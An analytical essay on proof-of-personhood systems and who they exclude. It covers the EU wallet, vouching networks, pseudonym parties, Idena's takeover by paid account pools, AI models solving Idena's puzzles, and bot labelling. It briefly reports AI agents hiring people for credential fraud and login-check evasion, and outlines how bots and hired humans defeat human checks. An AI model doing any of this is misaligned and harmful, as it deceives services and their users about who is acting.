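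Today's wallets can't enforce this limit. The issuer counts pseudonyms generated by the wallet, not names, and under the current design a user can delete a pseudonym, get another and collect a second batch of tokens. The wallet's designers keep a one-per-person pseudonym as a requirement, but the design doesn't support it yet. Until it does, the scheme can show that a European with an identity record is behind a visitor, but it can't stop one European from appearing as several people.

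People could also rent out their tokens. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents post jobs for people, including credential fraud and getting round login checks, at a median price of $25.

The scheme excludes people from outside the EU who have no such record, and anyone without a suitable phone. It also does little for people who distrust their government, because if the state runs the issuer, it learns who collects tokens and how often, though not where they use them. It can also stop a person from getting more tokens by revoking their identity record.

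Like the Swiss e-ID, the wallet is free and voluntary. The regulation also requires that people who do not use it keep their access to public and private services and to the labour market, and that they can still identify themselves by other existing means. This protects people who refuse more than the original British plan, which would have prevented anyone without the digital ID from starting a job. But the rule is easiest to apply where an older method exists, such as at a bank that already accepts passports. It is unclear what a forum that has never identified anybody would have to offer people who refuse.

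### Vouching

Systems based on vouching need no documents. Siddarth and colleagues reviewed such designs. In BrightID, one of the better-known examples, users confirm people they know, and the system then analyses the resulting network.

Fake accounts can easily vouch for one another but have trouble getting real people to vouch for them, and the analysis relies on this. Suppose a cheat creates 1,000 accounts and persuades five real members to vouch for some of them. The fakes may have thousands of links among themselves, but only five connect them to everybody else. A thousand ordinary members would have far more outside connections, so the software can treat the isolated cluster as suspicious.

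Some real communities, such as Hutterite colonies and perhaps groups of newly arrived refugees, also have many ties inside and few outside. Strict software shuts them out, but making it more lenient lets in patient cheats who make friends first. The system also needs a map of who knows whom, which a dissident may be less willing to reveal than a fingerprint.

Vouching avoids one cause of refusal. According to Porcelli, the SybilGuard paper, which proposed an early vouching method, argued that a central authority could easily control fake accounts but would scare users away by asking for sensitive information.

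Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a financial incentive to catch fakes. A newcomer submits a video of themselves and a deposit, and at least one member must vouch for them. Any member then has several days to challenge the application, and if an online court upholds the challenge, the challenger takes the deposit (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, *Compressed to 0*, 2024).

The deposit is an obstacle for poor applicants, and the video rules out people who object to being photographed. Someone who worries about surveillance may also prefer an iris code split between several universities to a video that strangers can inspect. Ohlhaver and colleagues consider checks by other members vulnerable to deepfakes, and cite a case in which someone accused a Proof of Humanity member of controlling other people's profiles.

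Some designers want to establish even more about a person. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim for evidence that a participant is "real, unique, and reputable". Reputation would help a service choose trustworthy members, but a newcomer or an outcast is just as human and may have nobody to vouch for that.

### Turning up in person

At Bryan Ford's pseudonym parties, people gather in many places at the same time, the organisers close the doors at a set moment, and each person collects one token on the way out. Nobody has to show documents, have friends vouch for them or give a name, and an AI program can't attend. The tokens expire, so people have to come back for the next gathering.

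The method excludes people who can't come, such as hospital patients, prisoners and anyone who has to work that day. The organisers can't add a second date, because other people could then attend both. A Saturday gathering would also exclude observant Jews, and a Sunday gathering would exclude some Christians.

Dishonest organisers could give extra tokens to their friends, although observers could catch this by counting the people who attend. It is much harder to stop somebody from paying people to attend and hand over their tokens afterwards.

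Encointer, a project that builds local currencies on this idea, replaces the large gathering with small ones. Its software randomly assigns participants to groups that meet at the same time, and the members of each group confirm who came. Random assignment makes it hard for accomplices to get into the same group. If a fifth of all participants are cheats and groups have ten members, cheats will be a majority in about 0.6% of groups. But this protects only against false reports of who came, so it doesn't stop someone from paying people to attend.

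### Idena's simultaneous puzzles

Idena moved the gathering online. It is a blockchain, launched in August 2019, that promised every verified person one vote and one share of the rewards, which it paid in its own cryptocurrency. Idena describes its method as a test that everyone in the world takes at the same time, without handing over personal information. Its sessions worked as follows:

1. A newcomer needed an invitation.
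2. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same hour. The interval grew with the network.
3. Each had two minutes to solve six puzzles. A puzzle showed four pictures in two different orders, and the participant picked the order that told a story. In one example, somebody takes flour, mixes in other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes.
4. In a longer phase afterwards, participants settled which answers were right. Other participants had made the puzzles from pairs of random words.
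5. An account became "verified" after two successful sessions and "human" after four. Missing or failing later sessions gradually cost it that status.

Few people could solve two sets of puzzles in two minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a rare person could maintain two accounts and a very rare person could maintain three.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards, and withdrawing the locked money destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the private key could withdraw the money right after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing, so a buyer would have been foolish to pay much.

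People who refuse to give a scan, a document or a name could have used Idena. But blind people could not solve its picture puzzles, and its fixed session time suited some countries better than others. For most of Idena's early life, sessions began at 13:30 Greenwich time, which is 22:30 in Tokyo and before dawn in California in winter.

### How organisers took over the accounts

Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. Then other users noticed that many accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. In December 2020 a Russian organiser admitted to finding more than 500 people who took the test for pay. Modified versions of the software also appeared that let people solve the puzzles without seeing the private key.

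The business was profitable because the rewards were high by local standards, so an organiser could pay well above the local rate and still keep most of the money. An account earned a median of $14 per session for perhaps 15 minutes' work, while Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia.

Idena's first measure, from December 2020, was to put watermarks on the puzzles to warn participants who might not know what they were taking part in, but these had little effect. In March 2021 it tried to get the organisers to operate openly by letting accounts join an official pool, which earned rewards for every account but had only one vote.

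This made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Suppose each account earns *c* for passing the test and *m* for helping to run the blockchain, and costs *t* in people's time and *n* for a computer that is always on. Before the change, a pool of *a* accounts made a profit of *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*). Afterwards it needed only one computer, so its profit was *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*. A pool of 100 accounts saved the cost of 99 computers, while someone with one account saved nothing.

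Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, and the share belonging to people on their own fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and traced payments between them to see which had the same owner. They concluded that 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards in May 2022. Three of them had about 19% of the accounts.

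The evidence that operators controlled the accounts in their pools is strong. In all 31 pools, accounts acted simultaneously or in sequence and money flowed to the operator, which suggests that the operators held the private keys. Nikulin, who co-wrote the study, founded Idena, and he and Berman own its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

The paper goes further and calls most of these participants "puppets" who did not understand what they were giving up. The evidence for this is weaker. It rests partly on the lack of complaints from participants, but people earning several times the local wage might have had nothing to complain about. Some cases are harder to defend, such as an Egyptian pool whose operator shared pictures of children taking part. Whether participants understood the bargain makes no difference to the network's security, though, because the operator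 controlled their accounts either way.

### One account each, but not one will each

A vote is supposed to count separate decisions, but a uniqueness check confirms only that each account belongs to a different living person. In a vote among 100 accounts, an organiser who controls 40 needs just 11 of the other 60 to win. The check can't detect this control, because the 40 accounts do belong to 40 different people.

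Idena avoided this outcome by giving each pool a single vote. In May 2022 the pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes, so independent users were able to move the network towards a system based partly on how much money people locked up. This defence worked because the pools' organisers mostly wanted money and didn't mind being visible, whereas somebody who wanted to swing a vote would have kept the accounts separate.

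Iris scans don't solve this problem, because an Orb would have found a different pair of eyes behind every account in a pool and approved them all. World's selfie check raises an organiser's costs, but a hired person can take the selfie and still follow instructions. Ohlhaver and colleagues regard the resale of iris credentials as a possible first step towards such pools. In Idena, organisers hired people on a continuing basis after the project had made one-off sales unattractive. Idena is one small network, so this may not happen everywhere, but the incentive exists wherever an account earns more than somebody will accept for handing it over.

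Checking for humans still makes it more expensive to run many accounts. An Indonesian organiser with more than 1,400 accounts had to find people to take the test and pay them again every few weeks, whereas a bot operator needs nobody. That cost is probably enough to stop most spam, but it is much less of an obstacle when each account brings in a regular income or a vote in a contest that somebody badly wants to win.

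### Can AI solve the puzzles?

Bots failed to create accounts during the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, but AI has since improved a great deal. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI models on 11,674 of Idena's puzzles. The best single model got 77.9% right and a combination of 15 models got 85.2%, compared with 95.3% for Idena's users and about 50% for guessing.

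Idena requires a score of 75% for "verified" status, which the best model could already reach. "Human" status requires 92% over at least 24 puzzles, or 23 correct out of 24. If each answer is independent and only the total counts, the combination of models would reach this about 11% of the time. A typical user would reach it about 69% of the time and might need more sessions. An attacker with enough invitations could run many accounts and keep the ones that passed.

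Those models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind today's. In *HLL*, the June 2026 test of other human-check puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on uncluttered pages. Anyone designing such a system now should assume current models can solve Idena's puzzles.

Idena's *Flip challenge* offers up to $55,000 for a program that solves the puzzles. It lists no winner, but this is poor evidence that AI can't solve them, because the program has to be open source and work without an internet connection, which rules out the leading commercial models.

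If AI can solve the puzzles, holding the sessions simultaneously no longer helps, because a program can take many tests at once. Pseudonym parties avoid this problem because participants must attend in person.

### Labelling the machines instead

All the methods so far put a mark on people. Lawmakers and engineers are also working on an approach that instead requires operators to label their AI systems.

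Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, gave August 2026 as the date when Article 50's transparency duties would take effect. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content date from September 2025, and the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

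Article 50 mainly helps someone who is talking to a chatbot. A program that upvotes stories or buys tickets may never chat with anyone, so the website needs a label that its own software can read. Engineers are drafting a standard for this called Web Bot Auth. An operator publishes a public key, its program signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature to decide whether to let the program in. Porcelli would let websites admit signed programs, such as search-engine crawlers, separately from people.

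A signature establishes less about an AI agent than a passport does about a person. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once, and that the same agent can respond differently to the same request. A credential can therefore show which agent is acting without guaranteeing what it will do. Existing standards can record that a person authorised one agent, but they don't handle cases where that agent passes the job to a second, which passes it to a third. Only 21.9% of organisations even treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

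Labels do help websites recognize bots run by honest operators. A search engine can prove that its crawler is its own, and a shop can admit a customer's agent without mistaking it for an attack. But suppose 600 people, 300 honest agents and 100 dishonest agents visit a website. If every honest agent carries a label, the website can set those 300 aside, but the remaining 700 visitors still include the 100 dishonest agents, the ones its owner was most worried about. An operator who wants to rig a vote has no reason to use a label that would get its program excluded. A regulator can fine a company with an address in Europe, but it may never find an anonymous operator abroad.

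When honest programs carry a label, a visitor without one might be a person or a dishonest bot, so labelling doesn't expose dishonest bots and doesn't single out people who refuse identification. When people carry proof of personhood instead, or lend it to their agents through World's AgentKit, suspicion falls on everyone who refused it.

The two approaches can work together. If honest agents identify themselves, a website has fewer unexplained visitors and can limit its checks for whether a user is human to accounts that behave suspiciously, as Reddit plans to do.

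### Several issuers side by side

A service that does need to count people could accept credentials from several issuers, as Adler and colleagues propose. Someone who rejects iris scans could then use a passport, and someone who distrusts the state could go to a gathering.

Each extra issuer lets a cheat have one more account, but a dishonest issuer is a much greater danger. It can sign credentials for as many machines as it likes, and every website that trusts it will let them in until somebody removes it from the list of accepted issuers. Somebody has to maintain that list. Stricter rules would make a fraudulent issuer less likely to get onto it, but might also exclude the small issuers that objectors prefer. Porcelli leaves open whether the list should be European, national or up to each website.

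The choice of issuer can also reveal information about the holder. In Porcelli's scheme a token names its issuer, which reveals the holder's country if issuers are national. If nearly everybody used the state's credential and a few hundred religious objectors used another, the token would mark them as objectors, much as the badge without a chip would have marked Andrea Hernandez at school. Cryptographers are working on proofs that hide which of several accepted issuers signed a credential.

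Even a long list of issuers would not satisfy somebody like Stephen Roy, who objected to unique identifiers of any kind.

| Method | What a person must show | Who issues the proof | Main attack | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport-chip proof | Signed data from a passport | A state, through an app | Copied data and second passports | New body scans | Official photographs and numbers, distrust of the state |
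| EU wallet with tokens | A state identity record, to one intermediary | A state, then a token issuer | Extra pseudonyms and rented tokens | New body scans, and compulsion while use stays voluntary | Official numbers, distrust of the state |
| Social vouching | Ties to existing members | Other members | Groups of accomplices | Scans, documents and official numbers | Revealing whom one knows |
| Proof of Humanity | A video, a deposit and a member's support | Other members, with an online court | Deepfakes and controlled profiles | Distrust of states | Being filmed, loss of privacy |
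| Gatherings | Themselves, at a set time | Organisers or fellow participants | Paid attendance and extra tokens | Scans, documents and permanent records | Being counted |
| Idena | Answers to timed puzzles | The network's software | Hired people and AI solvers | Scans, documents and names | Being counted, distrust of cryptocurrency schemes |
| Labelled AI agents | Nothing | The agent's operator | Leaving off the label | All objections to identifying people | None, but it does not prove personhood |

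## How many people a human check would leave out

Accepting several issuers lets in some cheats, so a service has to decide whether a single check would shut out enough people to justify accepting more than one. Earlier identification schemes offer few figures for estimating that number, because the governments and companies that ran them seldom counted the people who refused.

| Scheme | What people had to give | Who had to give it | Pressure to comply | Share refusing | Share unable | Alternative | Outcome |
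|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transvaal, 1907 | Ten fingerprints | Asian residents | Prison or deportation | About 94%, some of them intimidated | Unknown | None until 1908 | Most registered in 1908 on new terms |
| Britain, 1939–1952 | Name and address | Everyone | No ration book without a card | 61 prosecutions, 40 million entries | Unknown | None | Abolished |
| Alberta licences, 1974–2003 | A photograph | Drivers | No licence | 453 exempt drivers | Unknown | Licence without a photograph | Province ended the exemption |
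| US farm register, 2004–2010 | Address and contact person | Livestock farms | Mostly voluntary | Unknown, within the 63% not registered | Unknown | Staying off the register | Abandoned |
| British identity cards, 2006–2010 | Photograph and fingerprints | Eventually, most residents | Voluntary at first | 8% told a pollster they would | Unknown | Other documents, at first | Repealed |
| British digital ID, 2025–2026 | A state credential on a phone | New employees | No new job, as first planned | Unknown, never launched | Unknown | Passport or electronic visa, after a retreat | Dropped |
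| Swiss e-ID, 2025 | A face check | Residents who want one | None in law | Unknown, 49.6% voted no | Unknown | Physical documents in person | Approved, not launched |
| Aadhaar, by 2019 | Fingerprints, irises and face | Residents of India | Hard to get rations without it | About 0.15% of adults | Up to 3% of adults | Exceptions that often failed | Over 90% enrolled |
| World ID, 2023–2026 | An iris scan | Any adult who wants one | None in law, but payment in tokens | Unknown | Unknown | Selfie or document, if the service allows it | 18 million of a planned billion |
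| British age checks, 2025 | Face, document or other proof of age | Visitors to adult sites | No access to sites that comply | Unknown, visits fell by about a third | Unknown | Several methods, or sites without checks | Millions passed, many left |

Only India has figures that separate people who refused from people who wanted to enrol but hadn't managed to. The other figures measure different things, such as prosecutions, exemptions and poll responses, so averaging them would be meaningless.

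### What goes with refusal

Compulsion angered people in the Transvaal and in Britain, but it does not reliably make people refuse. Nearly all Indians in the Transvaal stayed unregistered in 1907 despite the threat of prison, while nearly everyone enrolled in wartime Britain and in India. The type of pressure may explain the difference. The Transvaal had to arrest and jail people one at a time, whereas a British family without a ration book had trouble getting food. When the Transvaal began to enforce registration through trading licences, mass resistance collapsed within months.

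Singling out one group isn't enough to cause refusal either. In 1903 the Transvaal also asked only Asians for thumbprints, and hardly anyone refused. New York's finger scans seem to have driven few people off welfare.

A new demand on the body also does not predict refusal across a whole population. Only about one Indian adult in 700 stayed out of Aadhaar by choice, while American ranchers stayed off a register that made no such demand. But it can matter a great deal within a small community. Hutterites held 250 of Alberta's 453 exemptions, so a refusal rate that is negligible across the province may be very high in a particular colony.

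The Swiss votes are the best evidence about distrust of the issuer, because Switzerland voted on a mainly private scheme and then a state one within five years. The yes share was almost 15 points higher for the state scheme, but the two schemes also stored data differently, and votes don't measure how many people would refuse identification.

Open mass refusal has usually had organised leaders. Indians in the Transvaal stayed away from registration when Gandhi asked them to, and most registered after he changed his advice. But leaders also emerge where people are already angry, and good organisation does not guarantee large numbers. NO2ID, for example, collected only about 11,300 pledges to refuse. Thirteen organisations produced a briefing that Statewatch published, and they helped to fight the digital ID before anyone had to refuse it.

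Ten cases are too few to show which of these five features matters most, because the features can be present or absent in 32 combinations. What people lose by staying out seems to predict how many stay out better than any of the five does. Few people stayed out when it meant losing food, but many did when it meant using a different website. The Transvaal in 1907 is the clear exception.

### The schemes nobody fought

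These cases are also a biased sample, because historians, judges and journalists write about schemes that people fought, and many schemes met almost no resistance. Buckley and Nurse (2019), in *The Language of Biometrics*, cite research in which 89% of people whose Apple device had a fingerprint reader used it. Millions of people began using fingerprint checks within a few years without a protest movement. Unlocking a phone is easier to accept than joining a register, because the owner can use a passcode instead and the fingerprint data stays on the device.

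The bias could be large. Suppose five out of 100 identification schemes provoke mass refusal, and historians write about all five but only five of the other 95. Half of those ten histories will be about schemes that met mass refusal, which is ten times the true rate.

It also weakens any conclusion about causes. To find out whether leaders cause people to refuse, a researcher would need to know how many identification schemes had leaders who called for refusal and were ignored, and few people have looked for such cases.

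The famous cases exaggerate how often people refuse identification openly. They also leave out some quiet refusals, possibly many, because a person who does without a service leaves no court file.

### What people tell researchers

For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in October 2024, nearly all of them in the United States or Europe. The researchers showed participants a video about personhood credentials, then asked how they would want to prove personhood in six settings, including a bank, a social network and an AI chatbot.

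Participants preferred a government document as proof in every setting except social media and chatbots. For chatbots, they most often chose a phone number, followed by an iris scan, but phone numbers do little to stop an attacker with many accounts. Most participants trusted governments more than any other issuer, with nonprofit organisations next. But one woman did not want a government credential for social media because she saw it as another layer of surveillance. Another said that travelling to an Orb was impractical, which could delay or prevent verification but is not a refusal.

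This study can't show what share of the public would refuse, because 87% of the participants had a university degree and 65% had a background in technology. It does suggest that one person may accept a credential at a bank and reject it on a forum.

Polls about iris scans give very different results, probably in large part because of their wording, since someone can be willing to use a scan and still prefer something else. Biometric Update's *Iris recognition edges fingerprint, face and palm biometrics for most willing use* reports that 62% of respondents in a British poll for the credit agency Equifax were willing to use iris or retina recognition, slightly more than for fingerprints. In a later international survey by Ping Identity, a login company, only 15% favoured retina scans for logging in without a password, Biometric Update reported.

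Buckley and Nurse came closer to what World requires by asking whether people would be comfortable with a government or a company holding their biometric data. For iris data, no more than 62 of their 282 respondents said yes to either. They recruited people through social media and their own contacts, so the exact share means little, but being willing to use a scanner is clearly different from being willing to let someone keep the data.

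British opinion has turned against digital ID. In Ipsos' *ID Cards* (2026), a January survey of 1,150 people, 46% opposed a digital national identity card and 25% supported one. Six months earlier, 32% had opposed one and 38% had supported one. An article from Bangor University (2026) blamed the scheme's troubles on the word "mandatory". The poll only partly supports this explanation, because 40% opposed even an optional card, compared with 48% for a mandatory one.

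Many of these opponents probably wouldn't refuse. When Ipsos asked people who opposed identity cards in general why, the most common reason, given by 60%, was that they already had identification. That sounds more like seeing no need for a card than objecting on principle, although 52% also said they distrusted the government. In March, a poll for the Tony Blair Institute, which campaigns for digital ID, found 43% in favour and 37% against. According to the institute's *More of UK public support digital ID than oppose, new research finds* (2026), explaining the benefits raised the lead from six points to between 16 and 25. People who change their answer after hearing one argument are unlikely to give up a job over the issue.

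The people who most firmly refuse identification may be missing from such polls. YouGov's *About ID Verification* describes an identity check that the company Yoti runs for YouGov's panel members. Verasight, another polling company, warns that people who are uncomfortable providing a document or a video drop out of the sample when a pollster demands one.

### What people then do

Most Americans support age checks in principle, but many are uncomfortable uploading their own identification. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 9,750 adults whether social media companies should make people verify their age, 78% were in favour and 10% against. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites an earlier survey in which two thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government document to a social media company.

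When people can easily leave a site, they avoid checks far more often than their opinions would suggest. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 79% of respondents backed age-check laws for adult content. But more than half of those asked by a website to prove their age admitted to getting around the check, most often by switching to a less regulated site.

A forecast based on how many people say they would refuse a check will probably overestimate refusals when people need the check for work or welfare, and underestimate them when people can avoid it with a click. Many Indians worried about linking Aadhaar to too many services, but nearly all adults had a number. The 8% of British people who said they would refuse to join the identity register never had to make that choice.

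Stated willingness predicts enrolment no better. *Nearly 70% in US, Canada say they would use mobile driver's licenses* (McConvey, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents said they were likely to adopt a licence on their phone. By its own account, World had reached about 1% of the population in Argentina and Chile in 2024, according to Primicias' *Empresa que escanea iris del ojo por criptomonedas busca expandirse en Ecuador*. Licences are more useful than World IDs, and World's low figure, like its worldwide total, probably reflects people putting off enrolment more than refusing it.

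### A worked estimate

To see how the three groups combine, suppose that 3% of intended users are unable to enrol, 2% refuse on principle and 40% put it off, all independently. The 3% is close to the share of Indian adults without an Aadhaar number, the 2% lies between India's 0.15% and the British poll's 8%, and the 40% is a guess.

A person enrols only if they are able to, do not refuse and do not defer, so the adoption gap is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.60, or 43%. The service could add an alternative route that halves inability and refusal, or spend the money on advertising that lowers deferral from 40% to 37%.

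| | Original check | With an alternative route | With advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Refusing | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Deferring | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Adoption gap | 43% | 41% | 40% |
| Unable or refusing | 4.9% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

A manager who looks only at adoption would choose the advertising, although it doesn't help anyone who was unable or unwilling to enrol. Among a million intended users, the alternative route removes the obstacle for about 25,000 people. About 40% of them then put off enrolling, as everyone else does, so adoption rises by only about 15,000. But if people later need the credential to open a bank account, those who were putting it off enrol, and the alternative route cuts the number left without an account from about 49,000 to 25,000.

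The assumption of independence makes little difference to the total. The original gap would be 45% if nobody belonged to more than one group, and 40% if the groups overlapped as much as possible.

The 3% could easily be too low for a credential that lives on a phone. The Institute of Development Studies notes that more than 1.5 million British people have no smartphone and that 4.5 million people in England lack the skills to use digital systems. The consumer group Which? points out that people can have trouble using services that rely on a digital ID, as well as getting the ID itself. This estimate would count someone as enrolled even if their proof failed when they needed it, as fingerprints did for many enrolled Indians at the ration shop.

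### How a voluntary check becomes compulsory

Each person who enrols makes those without a credential look more suspicious, and the effect can be large. Suppose a forum has 1,000 human members and 500 bots, and that no bot can get a credential.

| Humans verified | Humans unverified | Bots | Share of unverified accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
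| 900 | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 951 | 49 | 500 | 91% |

The last row uses the estimate above and assumes that everyone enrolls except those who can't or who refuse. The number of bots and the behavior of people without credentials are the same in every row.

The forum will eventually have reason to block all unverified accounts. If each bot does half as much harm as a human member does good, blocking the 500 bots is worth losing up to 250 people. Blocking would therefore benefit the forum once more than 75% of its human members had verified. The check could become compulsory without a law or anyone intending it.

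An alternative route to verification helps the people who can use it, but it slightly increases suspicion of anyone it doesn't suit, such as a person who objects to every unique identifier. If it leaves 25 people unverified instead of 49, the share of bots among unverified accounts rises from 91% to 95%.

The underlying argument comes from Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), which applied to personal information a result economists had worked out for sellers. For example, a buyer can't open a crate of oranges before paying but knows it holds at most 100. Sellers may stay silent but face stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would otherwise assume there were fewer. The seller with 99 then has the best crate among the silent sellers, and so has the same reason to speak. This continues down to the seller with one orange, who gains nothing by speaking.

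Peppet warned that privacy could unravel in the same way. As safe drivers accept monitors in their cars for cheaper insurance, insurers may start to assume that everyone else drives badly. He also quoted an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. The executive expected everyone to join because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

Giving people control over their data does not prevent this, since they disclose it themselves to avoid suspicion. Zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent it either, because the forum can still see who has no credential.

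People who hold a credential may still face suspicion. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest that if poor people often sold their credentials to AI systems, others might come to regard poor people in general as less authentic. This danger is plausible, because Idena's organisers did hire people in places where wages were low. The adoption gap would not include the people harmed in this way, because they would all have enrolled.

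### When the unraveling stops

The argument depends on conditions that don't always hold. Peppet discusses four limits, though he expected them to slow the process more often than to stop it:

- Disclosure may be costly. If enrolling means a day's travel to an Orb, many honest people won't do it, and the absence of a credential says little about them.
- People may have nothing to disclose and no way of proving it. A seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in the crate can't prove their ignorance. A refugee without papers similarly can't easily show a website that she tried to enrol and failed.
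- The audience may not draw the inference. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing consistently used them and makers of fattier dressing did not. Shoppers couldn't tell how bad an unlabelled bottle was, so the fattiest dressings could hide among the moderately fatty ones. This limit gives people less protection from a human check, because an account has only two possibilities to hide between.
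- A norm may make silence respectable. When American colleges made SAT admission-test scores optional, women and African Americans were more likely than other applicants to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that many of them considered the test unfair. If enough well-known and trusted users declined to verify on principle, readers would have less reason to assume that an unverified account was a bot.

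The forum example also assumes that the forum has no information about an account except that it lacks a credential. If the forum can see that an account has taken part in sensible conversations for ten years, the 83% no longer applies to that account. Reddit's plan to check only accounts that behave suspiciously relies on this kind of evidence. Such evidence is less helpful to newcomers, who have no history, and AI agents can build up a convincing history too.

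Lawmakers can also intervene, but Peppet argues that forbidding companies to ask for information rarely works, because people with something good to disclose will volunteer it. He thinks rules against using the information work better. In 2008, for example, after more than a decade of debate, the US Congress barred health insurers from using genetic information, so that people with good test results could not make everyone else look like a bad risk.

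A similar rule could stop a forum from banning people merely because they had no credential, while still letting it limit how fast a new account can post. The EU's requirement that people without a digital wallet keep their access to services has a similar aim. But the organizers of an online poll that allows one vote per person have to check whether they have already counted a voter, so they can't ignore a missing credential. They need another way to count people who refuse the standard check.
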